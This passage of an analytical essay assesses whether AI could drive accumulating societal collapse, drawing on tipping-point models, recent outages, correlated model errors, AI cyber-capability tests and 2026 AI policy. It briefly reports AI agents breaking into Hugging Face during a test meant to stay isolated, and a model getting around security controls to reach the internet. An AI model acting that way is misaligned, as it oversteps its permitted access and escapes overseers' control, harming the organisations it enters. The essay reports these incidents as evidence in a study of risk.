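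The claim that collapse becomes almost certain is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends largely on the word "indefinitely". Even a well-run civilisation with a steady 0.1% risk of collapse each year would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a thousand years. The long-run risk depends on whether the yearly risk rises or falls. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value each year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 10%. Manheim gives good reasons to think that some systems are becoming more fragile, but his examples don't show that the risk of complete collapse is rising.

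Manheim was more cautious in an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018). He wrote that hidden complexity alone could not create an existential risk, because some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total loss of food supplies. He feared that survivors would fight over what was left. On this view, the existential part of the danger comes from how people behave after the fragile technology fails.

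### Warnings before a tipping point

Kasirzadeh asks what signs might show that a society is about to lose its capacity to correct itself. One possible sign, drawn from mathematics, is slower recovery from disturbances. In Thorne's account, the rate at which a stable system returns to balance measures its resilience, so a system that recovers slowly is fragile. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, this rate falls towards zero, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. If a disturbance shrinks by half each month, an eighth of it is left after three months, but if it shrinks by only a tenth each month, 73% is left.

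People can look for slowing recovery without causing a disturbance, since small ones happen all the time. When recovery slows, each month's reading resembles the last one more closely, and the swings grow because new disturbances add to what remains of old ones. In the simplest model, the typical swing roughly doubles when the share of a disturbance that remains after a month rises from 50% to 90%.

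The best experimental evidence is in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), for which Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to one lake to change its food web and left a neighbouring lake alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

There is some evidence from human societies too. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, used the dates of building timbers to reconstruct how much people built each year in what is now the American Southwest. Several periods of Pueblo culture ended abruptly, after recovery had slowed and violence and inequality had increased. This is close to what the accumulation argument predicts, and it is the most direct support the argument has from this branch of science. However, these upheavals did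 not wipe out the Pueblo peoples, who still live there today.

Financial markets behaved differently. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, examined leading American share indices over the past century and found no slowing before the great crashes, though prices did become more variable. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that systems that crash by chance often show the same signals beforehand, so a researcher who studies only famous collapses will find false warnings. The lake experiment avoided this problem because the researchers chose the lake before it changed. The Pueblo study could not avoid it, but it found the pattern repeatedly, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

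Even a real warning sign would be hard to detect in data on trust or social cohesion. If a country surveyed trust once a year for 20 years, it could estimate how much of a change in trust carries over to the next year only to within about 0.4 either way, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too imprecise to tell a healthy society from one near a threshold. A large enough shock can also push a resilient system past the threshold without its recovery slowing first. A lack of warning signs is therefore little comfort, and finding them in one dataset is reason for concern but not alarm.

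### When the parts notice and react

None of these models includes anyone who understands what is happening. A tree can't move away from a fire, and the banks in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can't change whom they lend to after the loss. People constantly adapt by finding another supplier, repairing the broken part, or passing a law that forces banks to hold more cash. This favours the resilience side, and the research on power grids gives it some support, since adding operators who could see what was happening and respond reversed the finding on coupling in most cases.

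But a reaction that protects one part can harm the rest. In 2007 and 2008 India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to keep rice affordable at home, which helped drive up the world price and hurt importing countries. A bank run works in a similar way, since each depositor is sensibly protecting their own money. In terms of May's formula, people's ability to react can make ρ negative or positive, depending on whether they fix a threat or pass it on. They must also react in time, because damping would have little effect on strains that build up faster than institutions can respond.

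The models therefore support the resilience reply when substitutes are truly different, spare capacity exceeds the shock, and harm prompts people to correct it. They support Kasirzadeh's accumulation argument when AI reduces spare capacity in many places at once, makes essential services depend heavily on each other, or gives attackers a way to reach the hubs. A country's food supply can meet the first set of conditions while its banking system meets the second.

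The generator calculation is the most informative one for worldwide collapse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has ten regions, each with a 10% chance of collapsing this century. If the collapses were independent, the chance of all ten would be one in ten billion. If one collapse in twenty came from a cause that struck every region, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200. If AI then weakened institutions enough to double each region's chance to 20%, the independent risk would rise to one in ten million, which is still negligible, while the shared risk would rise to one in 100. Almost all the danger comes from shared causes. Disinformation, unemployment and unjust decisions that weaken one country therefore matter to this risk mainly if they also weaken others at the same time, or make one country's collapse more likely to bring down others.

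## What real failures show about how far disruption spreads

Kasirzadeh's argument requires strains that make one another worse and a trigger that turns them into a worldwide collapse. Several crises since 2008 have spread from one part of society to others, which makes them a test of both requirements. They are fairly clear evidence that strains can combine, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would follow.

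### How separate crises join

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gives the account closest to Kasirzadeh's. It describes three patterns that tend to occur together. In a "long fuse big bang", a stress builds for years until a system can no longer cope and changes abruptly. "Simultaneous stresses" build up in the same system and combine. In a "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure spreads through a tightly connected network. Slow stresses first overload several systems separately, and the resulting crises then merge and spread around the world.

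Their main example is the crisis of 2008. Decades of easy credit and light regulation had filled the world's banks with bundles of American mortgages whose risk nobody could judge. Meanwhile, rising demand for oil and declining output from old fields had left little spare production. The price of a barrel rose from $90 to nearly $150 in the first half of the year. Many Americans on tight budgets had bought houses in distant suburbs, with commutes of two hours or more, and could no longer pay for both petrol and their mortgages. Defaults soared, the bundles lost value, and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks stopped doing business with one another. Demand for oil then fell so far that a barrel cost less than $50 by the end of the year.

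The petrol price connects what would otherwise be two separate crises, but this link is the least certain part of the account. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the trigger. American house prices had been falling since 2006, and mortgage lenders began to fail in 2007, well before the oil price peaked. Expensive petrol probably worsened the crisis but is unlikely to have started it.

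They also distinguish stresses that add up from stresses that multiply. The parasite and the mosquito multiply, because a malaria outbreak needs both. Stresses that multiply are more dangerous together, but they are also easier to stop, because removing one is enough. If the strains Kasirzadeh describes need one another to do serious harm, a government could prevent the worst by dealing with whichever is easiest, but if each can do serious harm alone, it would have to deal with all of them.

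The theory explains past crises better than it predicts new ones, because prediction would need separate measures of a country's stress and its capacity to cope, and nobody has those measures.

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues developed the account in *Global polycrisis* (2024), after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that are causally entangled in ways that significantly damage humanity's prospects. They picture each crisis as a ball pushed out of a valley that slow stresses have made shallower. Crises in different systems can coincide because the systems share a stress, because one crisis sets off another, or because each feeds back on the other. They worry most about feedback between economic turmoil, nationalist authoritarianism and declining international cooperation, which they think could tip the world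 into mass violence. Their account of this feedback supplies some of what Kasirzadeh's sketch of the military subsystem leaves out.

Critics object that crises have always overlapped. Lawrence and colleagues accept that the 1970s oil shocks and the 2008 crisis were polycrises, but argue that the present one is unprecedented, partly because the world is far more connected. Cargo passing through container ports, for example, has more than tripled since 2000. They also think crises are becoming more frequent and more synchronised. Their evidence includes a list of disease outbreaks since 2002, but this is weak support because doctors have also become better at detecting outbreaks. They describe the links between crises as opaque and underexplored. The two papers make it credible that strains feed one another, but neither measures how strongly.

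### Five failures compared

The financial crisis and the pandemic began with strains or hazards that affected the whole world. The other three cases each began with a technical fault in a single product, power grid or group of data centres.

| Event | How far it spread | Time to recover | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | From American mortgages to banks, trade and jobs worldwide | World output recovered in 2010, US employment in 2014 | Central banks and governments supplied trillions of dollars and took over failing firms |
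| COVID-19, from 2020 | From health to almost every sector in every region | World output recovered in 2021; the World Health Organization ended the emergency in 2023 | Vaccines, immunity from infection and public spending |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters | About a week for most computers | The company withdrew a faulty update, and staff repaired the computers |
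| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Most of mainland Spain and Portugal, including trains, phones and card payments | Less than a day | Operators restarted the grid with hydropower and electricity from France and Morocco |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | From data centres in Virginia to apps, banks and other services in many countries | About 15 hours | Engineers corrected a faulty automatic system by hand |

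The technical failures spread to other sectors within minutes or hours, faster than the financial crisis did, but they ended much sooner. In each case the fault was in one identifiable place, and almost everything else still worked once engineers had fixed it. The financial crisis and the pandemic lasted for years because they bankrupted firms, killed people and left governments in debt. How fast and how far a failure spreads is therefore a poor guide to its lasting damage.

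CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out an update that made Windows computers crash. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers received it, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, because the organisations that buy such software often run essential services. Computers with other operating systems kept working. Delta Air Lines needed about five days to restore its schedule, while its main rivals recovered sooner from the same fault, so the length of the disruption also depended on how well each organisation had prepared. Hours earlier, an unrelated fault in Microsoft's cloud had disrupted several American airlines. Failures can coincide by chance, so anyone who claims that AI makes them coincide more often has to show an increase over the rate expected by chance.

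The Iberian blackout shows both effects of connection. Spain's links to France disconnected automatically, which kept the failure from spreading across Europe, and the same links then carried power back in. Homer-Dixon and colleagues also think that recovery depends partly on help from unaffected regions, which would be scarcer in a global crisis. The blackout fits this, since Spain and Portugal had working neighbours. But when the financial crisis and the pandemic reached almost every country, governments could still borrow, central banks could still create money, and laboratories could still develop vaccines. A worldwide crisis doesn't always use up every reserve, though the electricity stayed on in both of these.

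Recovery from all three technical failures also depended on people who could work without the automatic system. Technicians had to restart many of the crashed computers one at a time, often on site. At Amazon, two parts of an automatic system interfered with each other and left an address record empty, and the system could not repair it. If organisations let such skills disappear as AI takes over routine work, similar faults will take longer to fix.

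The world survived all five shocks, so they can't show how large a shock would cause a collapse. None involved a deliberate attack, as far as investigators have established. An attacker can strike again during the repairs, or first target whatever the repairs depend on. Nor did any of these cases combine a pandemic's duration with a blackout's loss of basic services. They are good evidence that a modest shock does not bring down the world as it is now, which counts against the view that it is already close to collapse, but they are much weaker evidence about a large attack on a world that AI has weakened over fifteen years.

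### When many decisions share the same mistake

AI could make failures coincide by giving many institutions the same weakness. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that this can do harm even if the algorithm is good. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise judges who work independently. For example, if one employer misjudges a good applicant, another may still hire her, but if both use the same tool, both are likely to reject her.

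Buying from different suppliers may be a weaker remedy than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 exam questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. If this pattern continues, the best models may become less useful as backups for one another as they improve.

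Forecasts show something similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the result harder to interpret. The errors are probably similar partly because the models were trained on much the same internet text and adjusted in similar ways to suit their users.

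*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that these numbers need a baseline. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 60%, so a simple calculation predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. The actual figure is 70%, even if the models have nothing in common except which questions they find hard. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only identical wrong answers. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree on more than a third of their mistakes.

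The practical harm from shared errors also depends on the comparison. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms rank applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject everywhere, so the 20% overstates the harm done by shared errors. They also cite theoretical work in which monoculture helps applicants on average, because those who receive offers receive more of them and can choose.

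A more serious worry for the accumulation argument is that institutions may use one AI system to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Suppose a model gets 10 questions wrong, and the model checking it would also get six of those wrong. If their wrong answers to those six match 60% of the time, three or four errors go unnoticed. If they matched only a third of the time, two would. The higher match rate nearly doubles the undetected errors, but the check still catches most of the 10.

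The most direct evidence of shared failure concerns suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's rented computing, and many AI products run on it, so a fault like Amazon's can stop products that have nothing else in common. In finance, another worry is that similar models would react to the same news in the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, warned about both dangers in November 2024 and asked regulators to fill gaps in their data on how firms use AI. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. Both institutions were describing what could happen.

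People can make the same mistake at the same time without AI. Before 2008, investors and regulators around the world underestimated the same risk, and the rating agencies gave their best grade to some of the worst mortgage bundles. AI adds to the danger only if its errors are more alike than those of the people it replaces. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which different language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, which hints that their errors might be more alike too. We don't know whether the same holds for decisions about loans, trades or emergencies. AI has probably made some failures more likely to coincide, mainly through shared suppliers, but nobody has traced a major crisis to models making the same mistake.

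### An attack on three continents

The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is an AI-driven cyberattack on the power grids of three continents, and AI's ability to carry out attacks has grown quickly since she wrote it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without help. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of about sixfold a year. Two later models exceeded that trend.

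In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had taken control of the protected research section of a much better defended network. The designers had not planted a way in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model failed every time.

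Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. The network was small, some of its protections were off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

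The cost may matter more than the skill. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, so the computing for 100 such attacks would cost about $17,000. Attacking many organisations at once used to require many expert teams, which few groups besides governments could assemble. Real attacks would need more preparation and often fail, but AI would help an attacker most with simultaneous attacks, which Kasirzadeh's scenario requires.

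Electricity depends on industrial controls that are separate from office networks, so breaking into an office network does not cut off the power. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (October 2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight goals the consultancy Booz Allen set for them in a laboratory version of a factory, including moving a robotic arm. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could do, but much faster, and they paused for human approval before any physical action. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports a study by the security firm Frenos in which leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, compared with 36% for the best freely downloadable model. Some plans omitted essential steps, and the study did not show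 that a model could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. Both firms sell security services, so they gain from alarming results.

Attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states in the six months to October 2026 and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test that was meant to stay isolated. So AI systems can attack real organisations without authorisation, and other attackers can damage real infrastructure, but no known attack by AI systems has damaged infrastructure on a large scale.

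The best-known cyberattack on a power grid, in western Ukraine in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario affects billions of people, thousands of times as many, across grids with different operators, equipment and rules. An attacker would have to find a way into each grid, or a weakness that many of them share, such as one widely used piece of software. AI makes it easier to break into each grid, and growing reliance on a few suppliers could make attacking a shared weakness more effective. An AI-assisted attack that causes a serious regional blackout is plausible now. One that blacks out three continents remains speculative, but it is less far-fetched than when Kasirzadeh's paper appeared.

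The consequences would depend mostly on how long the power stayed off. Grids on three continents could not all import electricity from their neighbours as Spain and Portugal did, but many have hydroelectric or other plants that can start without outside power. If operators restored most of the supply within a few days, many people would die and the economic damage would be enormous, but the factories, farms and institutions would still be there. The consequences could be much worse if attackers destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. AISI's test measured access to computers, not damage of this kind. Spare transformers, and staff who can run a substation by hand, would shorten the blackout whether or not an AI had caused it.

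## Whether societies can adapt as fast as AI changes them

A country can have spare transformers, trained staff and honest courts and still fall behind if new problems arrive faster than it can deal with the old ones. The third step of the accumulation argument is that societies lose the capacity to correct the damage. This could happen because courts, newspapers and regulators get worse at their jobs, or because they stay as good as they are now but are too slow.

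### Too fast rather than too much

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes this kind of failure using simple models, including one of the climate. In the ball-and-valley picture, a shock can push the ball over the ridge, or a stressor can shrink the valley until it no longer holds the ball. The paper adds a case in which the valley keeps its shape but slides sideways. The ball rolls along if the valley slides slowly, but if the valley slides too fast, the ball lags behind until the ridge passes beneath it, which researchers call rate-induced tipping.

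In their simplest example, x is the state of a system, p is the pressure on it, and m is the strength of its tendency to recover. The state changes over time according to

dx/dt = (x + p)² − m

while the pressure rises at a steady rate r. At any fixed pressure, the system has a stable state at x = −p − √m and a ridge at x = −p + √m. More pressure moves both by the same amount, so the system can live with any level of pressure if it has time to adjust.

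The effect of speed is easier to see in terms of the system's position relative to the moving valley, y = x + p. Since p grows at rate r, dy/dt = y² − m + r. If r is below m, the system falls slightly behind and then keeps pace. If r is above m, the right-hand side is positive whatever y is, so the system drifts towards the ridge, crosses it and runs away. With m = 1, a system that starts in its stable state is at y = −1 and the ridge is at y = +1:

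| Rate of rise (r) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at y = −0.71 and keeps up indefinitely |
| 1.1 | Crosses the ridge after about 8 units of time |
| 1.5 | Crosses the ridge after about 2.7 units of time |

At a rate of 1.1, the system takes eight units of time to reach the ridge, and after six it is still less than two thirds of the way there. A society in that position could cope for years and seem only a little behind. But even at a rate of 1.5, the system returns to its stable state if the pressure stops rising before the system reaches the ridge.

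The speed of change a system can withstand also depends on its condition. By Ashwin and colleagues' formula, a shock that carries the system three quarters of the way to the ridge lowers the critical rate from 1 to 0.75. If the system's tendency to recover weakens from 1 to 0.4, a rate of 0.5 that was safe before becomes too fast. Losing the means of correction and having too little time to use them are therefore parts of the same problem.

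Nobody has an equation like this for a society. The model has one quantity and a pressure that rises forever, while real pressures such as job losses eventually level off. Still, the analogy shows a gap in the resilience reply, whose evidence mostly concerns how much disruption societies have withstood. A society that can withstand a given amount of disruption could still fail if the same amount came too fast.

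### How fast AI and institutions move

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The speeds at which AI and political institutions change can both be estimated, though not very well.

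| What changes | Speed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks AI can complete | Doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to early 2026 | One skill, measured in tests |
| Share of US firms using AI | Doubled about every 13 months from 2023 to 2026 | The Census Bureau broadened its question, which probably inflates the growth |
| California's law on the most advanced AI | 23 months from the first bill to a law in force | One state, whose governor vetoed the first version |
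| The European Union's AI Act | 40 months from proposal to entry into force | Many of its duties apply only later |
| Ending Robodebt | About four years from launch to the government's concession | One case, in which officials ignored legal advice |

If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than 300-fold in the time the EU took to pass its law. Over the same period, AI use would spread from a fifth of American firms to nearly all of them at its measured pace. Neither trend has to continue, and the legal cases are too few to be a representative sample. Legislatures can move much faster when harm is obvious. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns.

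These speeds are in different units, so nobody can calculate an answer by putting them into the formula, but they can still be roughly compared. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, slow adoption delays job losses and unjust decisions but not attacks, so the danger from hacking follows capability much more closely. The law is slower than both adoption and capability, but it lags much further behind on attacks than on job losses and unjust decisions.

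AI development may be accelerating. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, claims that every new version of its model Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote more than nine tenths of the code added in September. According to a Fudan University summary of an earlier Anthropic report, the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and a company selling shares has reason to sound impressive. But if the pressure on society does speed up, its past success in adapting will be weak evidence that it can keep up.

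### Gaining time to adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that governments focus too much on controlling what AI can do and who can use it. Such controls get harder over time because training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim in 2022 to match it for a tenth of the price. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI ability that a given number of people already have. They compare adapting alongside controls to building flood defences while also cutting carbon emissions.

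"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through a chain from development to diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Societies can adapt at the last three stages by avoiding harmful use, defending against initial harm and remedying wider impact. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements to track and prosecute attackers. Defence could mean AI that finds and repairs flaws in the grid's software. Remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and regular drills in restarting the grid. The paper offers a method for finding such measures, but it does not assess how well they would work, so it is not evidence that they would suffice.

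Societies adapt by repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking the result. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. In Britain, pedestrian deaths rose with the car and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Smoking also fell, but only decades after people widely understood the danger. Bernardi and colleagues expect adapting to AI to be harder because it changes quickly and its harms often arrive indirectly. They also warn that some harms may be permanent if nobody stops them early. For example, mass unemployment that had already destabilised a country would be harder to deal with than the first layoffs.

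Companies can gain time by releasing a powerful model in stages, or by giving it first to defenders, who can then find and fix weaknesses before similar models become widely available. How much time they gain depends on how quickly others catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models. If his estimate is right, defenders may have less than a year. That is long enough to fix a widely used program, but about half the time California needed for its law.

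Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, does not think this approach should be a priority. He thinks AI could surpass people in every area in about five years and that human extinction may be more likely than not. He calls other efforts at resilience "meaningless" if that happens, and wants an international ban on more powerful systems. His conclusion follows if his forecast is right and a ban is achievable. But a ban would leave existing systems in use, and if Vredenburgh is right that those are enough to produce accumulative risk, societies would still need to adapt.

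Adaptation will also be uneven. In *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, an essay collection from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the legal scholar Fernando Barrio argues that societies with strong institutions will be able to contest and shape AI systems, while others will have systems imposed on them that are hard to refuse. In the same collection, Antoine Vergne, who organises citizen participation in government, expects democratic oversight to become much harder to add once AI is part of a country's infrastructure. These are opinions, though the Robodebt and Dutch cases support Barrio's. The risk of a worldwide collapse depends most on whether the countries that adapt well are numerous and large enough to help the rest.

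### AI that helps with repair

AI could also help societies recover faster, which would raise m in the model. If the rate of pressure triples from 0.5 to 1.5 while m doubles from 1 to 2, the system still keeps up. If m rises only to 1.4, it doesn't. Both the accumulation argument and the resilience reply therefore have to compare pressure with recovery, not just show that AI speeds up harm or helps with repair.

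The case is strong in computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Defenders can also test their own systems before anyone attacks. But a hospital that runs old software with a small technical staff may take months to install a fix. AI could therefore help attackers immediately but many defenders only later.

Science offers similar promise with a similar complication. In October 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks, some at least ten times better than published designs, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* (2026). In November it disclosed that unreleased models had helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. If such work exposes a weakness, engineers can replace the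 standard before criminals learn to break it, provided the finders disclose it and the engineers work quickly enough. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

Public administration may have the most to gain from AI. An executive order in September added an AI chatbot to America.gov, the American government's website for public services. AI could also help governments find their own mistakes. A system that read every private tribunal ruling on Robodebt could have reported the pattern in 2017. But the department's own lawyers had already warned of the problem, and nobody acted. AI can help find mistakes sooner, but it helps much less when officials don't want to find them.

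### What monitoring would have to measure

Kasirzadeh proposes that many bodies track accumulated harm from AI to find out whether societies are keeping up. Each would watch its own sector and share data with the others, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. At present, she argues, experts on bias, job losses and catastrophic risk use separate frameworks, so they may miss a danger that builds up across their fields. She thinks the danger from a single superintelligence calls instead for central control, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation.

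Her proposal doesn't specify what these bodies should count. Based on the idea of rate-induced tipping, they could compare the speed of change with the speed of correction in each sector. In benefits or lending, a regulator could record how quickly AI takes over decisions and how much time passes between the first complaint about a faulty system and its repair. It could also count how many organisations can still do the work by hand and how many rely on the same supplier. Rising adoption would be alarming if repairs were also taking longer and manual skills were disappearing, but not by itself.

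Repair times could reveal a dangerous trend sooner than surveys of trust, which would take decades. A regulator that handles a couple of thousand similar complaints a year could probably tell within two years whether the typical repair had become 10% slower. But complaints leave out people who never learn that AI was involved, and a government that discourages complaints would seem to be doing well. Harms such as lost trust may produce no complaints at all. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often contributes to harm less directly than cigarettes or carbon dioxide do, which makes incident reports less complete.

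Someone also has to act on what monitors find. The Dutch ombudsman and Australia's government lawyers were, in effect, monitors, and their warnings achieved nothing for years. A network of monitors would need the power to suspend a system, or a legislature willing to act on its warnings.

### What changed in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a rough test of whether societies can correct AI's course. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Critics called the letter naive about China and an attempt to win rules that favour large companies, and asked why the signatories did not simply stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start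 with American regulation. The letter changed no policy directly, but it showed that many people close to the technology thought its pace was dangerous.

Companies acted faster than governments. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its strongest models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve later models.

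These sacrifices were real but limited. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, but smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A six-week halt is less than a third of the time AI's hacking ability has been taking to double. Because rivals are only months behind, a company that stops alone mostly gives up its lead.

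Agreeing to stop together might be illegal, since competitors who jointly limit output can look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article. Amodei wants a federal law instead, with compulsory audits, independent assessors inside each company and an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve, but they did not say what should happen to a company that broke it. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needs to slow down.

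American states have gone furthest in making rules binding. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law limits how fast companies may develop AI, so they mainly affect the first step of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle, finding out what is going wrong. Because Congress has debated overriding state laws, Amodei has asked that any federal law set a minimum that states may exceed.

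The federal government refused to slow development. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the predictions of harm (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). His main reason is competition with China, which Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) considers unlikely to change before a major incident. The refusal has some justification, because a slower America might lose influence over how the technology develops.

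The government's alternative was a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), but by December it had only set dates. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The January deadline is more than six months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.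 That interval is short for public policy, but AI's hacking ability has been doubling in less time.

The government did use its existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, opened an investigation into several leading companies. A task force created on 4 October is considering how to apply liability law to AI and must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of that date, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

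Public opinion has moved ahead of the law. In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). The Democrats' victory in November may bring federal rules closer, although voters had many other reasons for choosing them. Several means of correction worked, in that people noticed the danger, employees spoke up, companies stopped for a while and voters could change their representatives. The slowest step was turning alarm into rules that bind unwilling companies.

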